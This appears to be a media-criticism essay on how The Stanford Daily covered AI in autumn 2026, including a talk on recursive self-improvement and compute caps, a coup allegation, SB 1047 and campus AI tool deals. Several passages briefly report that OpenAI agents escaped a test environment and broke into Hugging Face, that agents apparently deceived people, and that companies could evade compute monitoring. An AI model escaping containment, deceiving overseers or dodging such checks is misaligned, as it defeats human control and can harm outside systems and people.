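About 200 people came to HAI on Monday, November 9, 2026, to hear Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. He had resigned from Anthropic in September with a viral post in which he accused both companies of moving too fast and raising the risk of human extinction. The political scientist Rob Reich interviewed him on stage. Grayson's news report on the conversation, published four days later, is the fullest treatment of catastrophic AI risk found in searches of The Daily.

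### Coxon's case for a slowdown

Coxon's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts the threshold at the point where AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. That successor can then train the next one faster, and progress may become too fast for the people meant to supervise it.

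Reich asked whether the world was "on the brink of an intelligence explosion". Coxon described what such models would be good at, including strategy, forecasting and persuasion, but did not say when this would happen. His career advice was that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and "after that, it's all politics for all of us". He gave this advice even though he had just quit one of those companies and wanted them to slow down.

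Others besides Coxon expected this so soon. A week after the Daily's report, Hashim and colleagues wrote that by some accounts AI could reach recursive self-improvement as early as the next summer, and cited a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* had reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of the extinction risk over the next ten years. Grayson did not include that estimate alongside Coxon's claims, and attributed the warning that self-improving AI could be harder to control only to "experts".

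Coxon wanted governments to cap training at 5 percent of AI computing power. Companies also use their chips to serve customers, so existing products could keep running under the cap while new models arrived more slowly. An international agency, perhaps resembling the physics laboratory CERN, would monitor chips to check what they were computing. Coxon wanted to use the extra time for alignment research.

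Coxon's 5 percent limit would be drastic. Larsen and Dean (2026) published a similar plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, five days after the Daily's report. Their example company spends 64 percent of its computing on making AI more capable. It would have to cut this work by about three-quarters under their 15 percent cap, and by more than nine-tenths under Coxon's if his "training" covers the same activities. They roughly estimated that their cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they thought would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Monitoring matters as much as the size of the limit, because a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody checks, as Lifland (2026) explained in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

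Neither of the two Stanford professors whose questions appear in the report disputed the danger. When Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe", Reich asked whether he would prefer "a benevolent technocrat in charge", and Coxon said "Yeah, ideally." Mehran Sahami, who chairs the computer science department, asked whether companies could measure, before releasing a model, the mass unemployment it would cause. Coxon said the effect was hard to measure and recommended releasing models in small steps.

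Before he interviewed Coxon, Reich had already said at a September panel, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, that apparent deception by OpenAI's agents gave "genuine cause for concern". He is also an associate director of HAI, which sponsored the talk, but Grayson introduced him only as a political science professor and later mentioned his new role advising the governor. It would have been easy to find a sceptic on campus, such as Paul Edwards, who teaches the extinction course and had told The Washington Post in 2023 that an AI takeover was "not happening".

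### The coup allegation

Much of what Coxon said was argument that readers could judge for themselves, such as his claim that giving everyone equally good AI would not keep them safe, because attack is easier than defence in biological warfare. But he also made accusations about people who were not on stage. He said the leading companies gave "lip service" to slowing down to prevent a mass exodus of employees. He accused Anthropic of going straight for recursive self-improvement. He said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, "only say things that benefit their stock price".

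The gravest accusation was Coxon's claim that some of the AI 2027 forecast's authors and people at the Constellation Institute, an AI safety research centre, had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world. Grayson wrote that Coxon "noted" this, which implies that the claim is true, and did not say who took part or how Coxon knew. Grayson included no reply to the allegation from Constellation, the forecast's authors or Anthropic, though The Daily's standards call for reporters to seek one.

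Even if Coxon was right, people who discuss whether a coup would be good are not necessarily planning or supporting one. Several people who wrote AI 2027 work at the AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's plan for independent auditors to check AI companies. This does not settle what anyone said in private, but it shows that they were easy to find. Anthropic also had a public position, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including Anthropic.

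### The Stanford Review alleges a campaign

The Stanford Review, which had attacked earning to give years earlier, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) on October 29, two weeks before the Daily's report. The article alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It presented Coxon's resignation as part of this effort and said the movement had exploited it, along with two events from July: the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, by AI company employees, and an attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

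Much of the evidence concerns Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits that gave the letter organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Wang pointed out that Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so that job is weak evidence of a wish to slow technology down. Adler had also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic. One of Encode's funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gave money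 to SERI.

Wang also noted that two congressmen introduced AI bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and that Anthropic ranked first or second among each man's contributors. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings count money from a company's employees and its political action committee. One bill was an amended version of an existing proposal, and Ted Lieu, who sponsored the other, cited the attack as his reason.

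This evidence shows that people behind the letter had worked in effective altruist circles and shared some funders. It does not show a premeditated campaign, since none of it is a plan, a message or a meeting. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so activists could at most have taken advantage of it. An existing network may well have reacted quickly. Some of its members have worked together, but they have done so publicly, as when Lifland opened his November post by thanking Hedley for feedback.

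The letter also asked for less than a mandated slowdown. It requested the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Review's figure of 1,300 signatories was about right, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number at roughly 1,337 in his newsletter. Shared funding does not explain why so many employees of competing companies signed.

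Coxon's statements fit poorly with the Review's theory connecting the slowdown campaign to Anthropic's political money. He accused Anthropic of racing ahead and told a Stanford audience that people in AI safety had discussed a coup.

The charge was not new either. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists. The Philadelphia Inquirer described well-funded political committees that oppose regulation, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. The committees say the AI safety community is impeding American progress. A reporter could trace similar connections among opponents of regulation through their jobs and donations. The Review's passages on Hedley and Adler include no response from either of them, and the Daily's account of the alleged coup talk has the same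 omission.

### Loneliness and the race to go public

A week after Coxon's talk, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, joined a panel in a class on the midterm elections. Kawooya (2026) reported in *Levin, AI experts weigh perils and promise of emerging tech* that the discussion centred on young people who use AI for companionship or mental health support. Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general, said the "frictionless intimacy" of AI was making loneliness worse, because real relationships involve people who challenge one another. He said one in two young Americans was lonely. His 2023 advisory on loneliness gave roughly that figure for adults, so he may have had newer data or the article may have confused the two groups.

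The panellists also blamed the companies' incentives. Levin said AI companies had a financial reason to push towards the frontier because they were racing to sell shares to the public. By November 20 Anthropic had done so at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. Margrethe Vestager, a former European competition commissioner, complained of "a crazy race" among "very few men" to produce the most dangerous technology. Coxon had made a similar point to his audience about financial incentives. People worried about extinction and people worried about lonely teenagers, who often compete for attention, agreed here about what was driving the companies.

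Nobody on the panel represented an AI company. The journalist Kara Swisher called the people who build AI "techno-narcissists". When someone asked about Stanford's responsibility for the leaders it produces, Levin, the mildest of the four, said that students should hear a range of views, including those of tech industrialists, and learn to consider how their decisions affect other people. This was a reasonable answer about teaching, but it didn't address the university's own dealings with the industry.

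On the day of the panel, the Daily ran another warning, *‘Real 2008 vibes’* (Iyer, 2026), which covered a campus visit by Paulina Borsook, who wrote the book *Cyberselfish*. Borsook criticised the AI boom and technology companies.

### SB 1047 and the governor's advisers

Stanford researchers have taken both sides in California's debate over AI safety laws. SB 1047, a state bill introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut the models down, and undergo yearly audits. Andrew Bempong, a master's student in computer science, attacked the bill in *SB 1047 and the enduring tech-policy divide* (2025), a From the Community piece in The Stanford Daily.

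Bempong argued that lawmakers who did not understand the technology had planned for "imagined future catastrophes" and neglected existing problems such as algorithmic bias, privacy breaches and disinformation. He feared that vague rules and heavy fines would discourage Stanford researchers from publishing. He also quoted HAI co-director Fei-Fei Li, who said a kill switch would "further dampen the efforts" of students and academics already short of data and computing power.

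The op-ed never mentions that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill more than seven months earlier. An editor should have caught this during the required revisions. Bempong also overstated the bill's reach by writing that it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or used a great deal of computing power, when the final text required both. Very few university projects cost close to that much. Li's objection is stronger because it concerns an indirect effect. If companies stopped releasing their models for fear of liability, academics could no longer use them. But Bempong did not mention that Li had a commercial interest in AI as a co-founder of the company World Labs.

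California passed a lighter law on transparency, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. A year later Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and the creation of a kill switch, and chose Reich as one of four experts to advise on it. For *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*, Pinney (2026) interviewed Reich about the Hugging Face attack. Reich called an escape-proof testing environment a "band-aid" and wanted better ways to measure what AI systems can do. "We're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical", he told The Daily. The attack supports his point about AI agents escaping control, although it was nothing like the mass-casualty events that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

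Pinney took everything else from press releases and public profiles, and didn't quote any critics or anyone from an AI company. The article includes Newsom's accusation that President Trump ignored his duty to protect Americans, but no reply from the White House. It also calls California's oversight framework the nation's first without attributing the claim. These two cases show that Stanford influences state policy, though not always in the same direction. One leader of HAI argued against a kill switch, and another now advises the governor who ordered work on one.

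### Free tools from three AI companies

Stanford gives all its students, faculty and staff free access to ChatGPT Edu, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude until the end of summer 2027. About 15,000 students and 1,800 faculty had used them by late November, according to *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism* (Schmidt, 2026). A university committee had recommended broad access partly for fairness, since not every student can afford a subscription. The tools became available on June 30, about two weeks before The Daily's editors publicly defended their own ban on AI-written work.

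Schmidt wrote that "some faculty members" saw the partnerships as problematic but quoted only one, the computer scientist Keith Winstein, whose name the article misspells. His quotation is about universities teaching people to create knowledge and does not mention the deals. Two other teachers were more favourable. One of them, Daniel Edelstein, directs COLLEGE, the first-year programme that includes the extinction course. He bans technology from its classrooms but saw no reason to deny students better tools when anyone can use AI.

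The article does not cover what Stanford pays, what happens to students' data or what the companies gain. It also does not mention that Coxon had accused two of the three suppliers of endangering humanity when he spoke on campus three weeks earlier. It does mention the University of California's deal with OpenAI and complaints from the university's faculty that nobody had properly consulted them.

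Other articles from the same autumn reported further links with industry. *UGS passes resolution for student safety amid AI controversy* (Griffith, 2026) described a student campaign against corporate influence on the careers office, where companies pay $15,000 a year for the top level of access. *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) reported that OpenAI is a partner in a Stanford project to supervise medical AI. The opinion piece *Saying hi to HAI* (Srinivasan, 2026) praised HAI for "cutting out the corporate middleman" and criticised OpenAI for using discounts to push ChatGPT Edu on universities, but did not mention that Stanford had adopted it that summer. Stanford Critical AI wrote in its manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?*, that "there is no Silicon Valley without Stanford, and no Stanford without Silicon Valley."

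### Sixteen AI articles from autumn 2026

Searches turned up 16 Daily articles about AI from September 22 to December 3, 2026. They are a sample and not a complete count.

Most of the articles on teaching and tools are short reports on university programmes. In *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies*, Weiner (2026) quoted a vice provost who said "Humans are losing market share with our students". Weiner's later article, *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise*, covered a fund for rethinking courses. *Stanford offers new courses in AI prompting and vibecoding* (Goldberg, 2026) described classes that require little or no technical background. In *Stanford researchers weigh AI applications in education, science*, Marwaha (2026) interviewed two researchers who want AI to assist teachers and scientists without replacing them.

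The largest story about harm from AI concerned a banner for which Stanford's housing and dining department had used AI to alter a photograph of three students. The alteration replaced one student with a figure of a different race and gender and slimmed the faces of the other two. In the column *What the AI-altered banner should teach us*, Gupta (2026) asked the university to publish the findings of its investigation.

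| Main subject | Articles | Authors and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | Grayson, November 13 |
| Policy | 1 | Pinney, October 13 |
| Teaching and tools | 7 | Marwaha, September 22; Srinivasan (opinion), September 23; Weiner, October 19; Vuong, October 22; Goldberg, October 23; Weiner, December 3; Schmidt, December 3 |
| Other harms | 7 | Three reports on the altered photograph, September 23, September 24 and October 1; Griffith, October 15; Gupta (opinion), October 22; Iyer, November 16; Kawooya, November 18 |

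Some of these articles could go in another row. Vuong's is about making medical AI safe, and Pinney's discusses AI agents that escaped control. Finding one or two more articles on catastrophic risk would also change the proportions noticeably. Still, five of the 16 dealt at least partly with the banner, and only one was mainly about the possibility of AI killing everyone.
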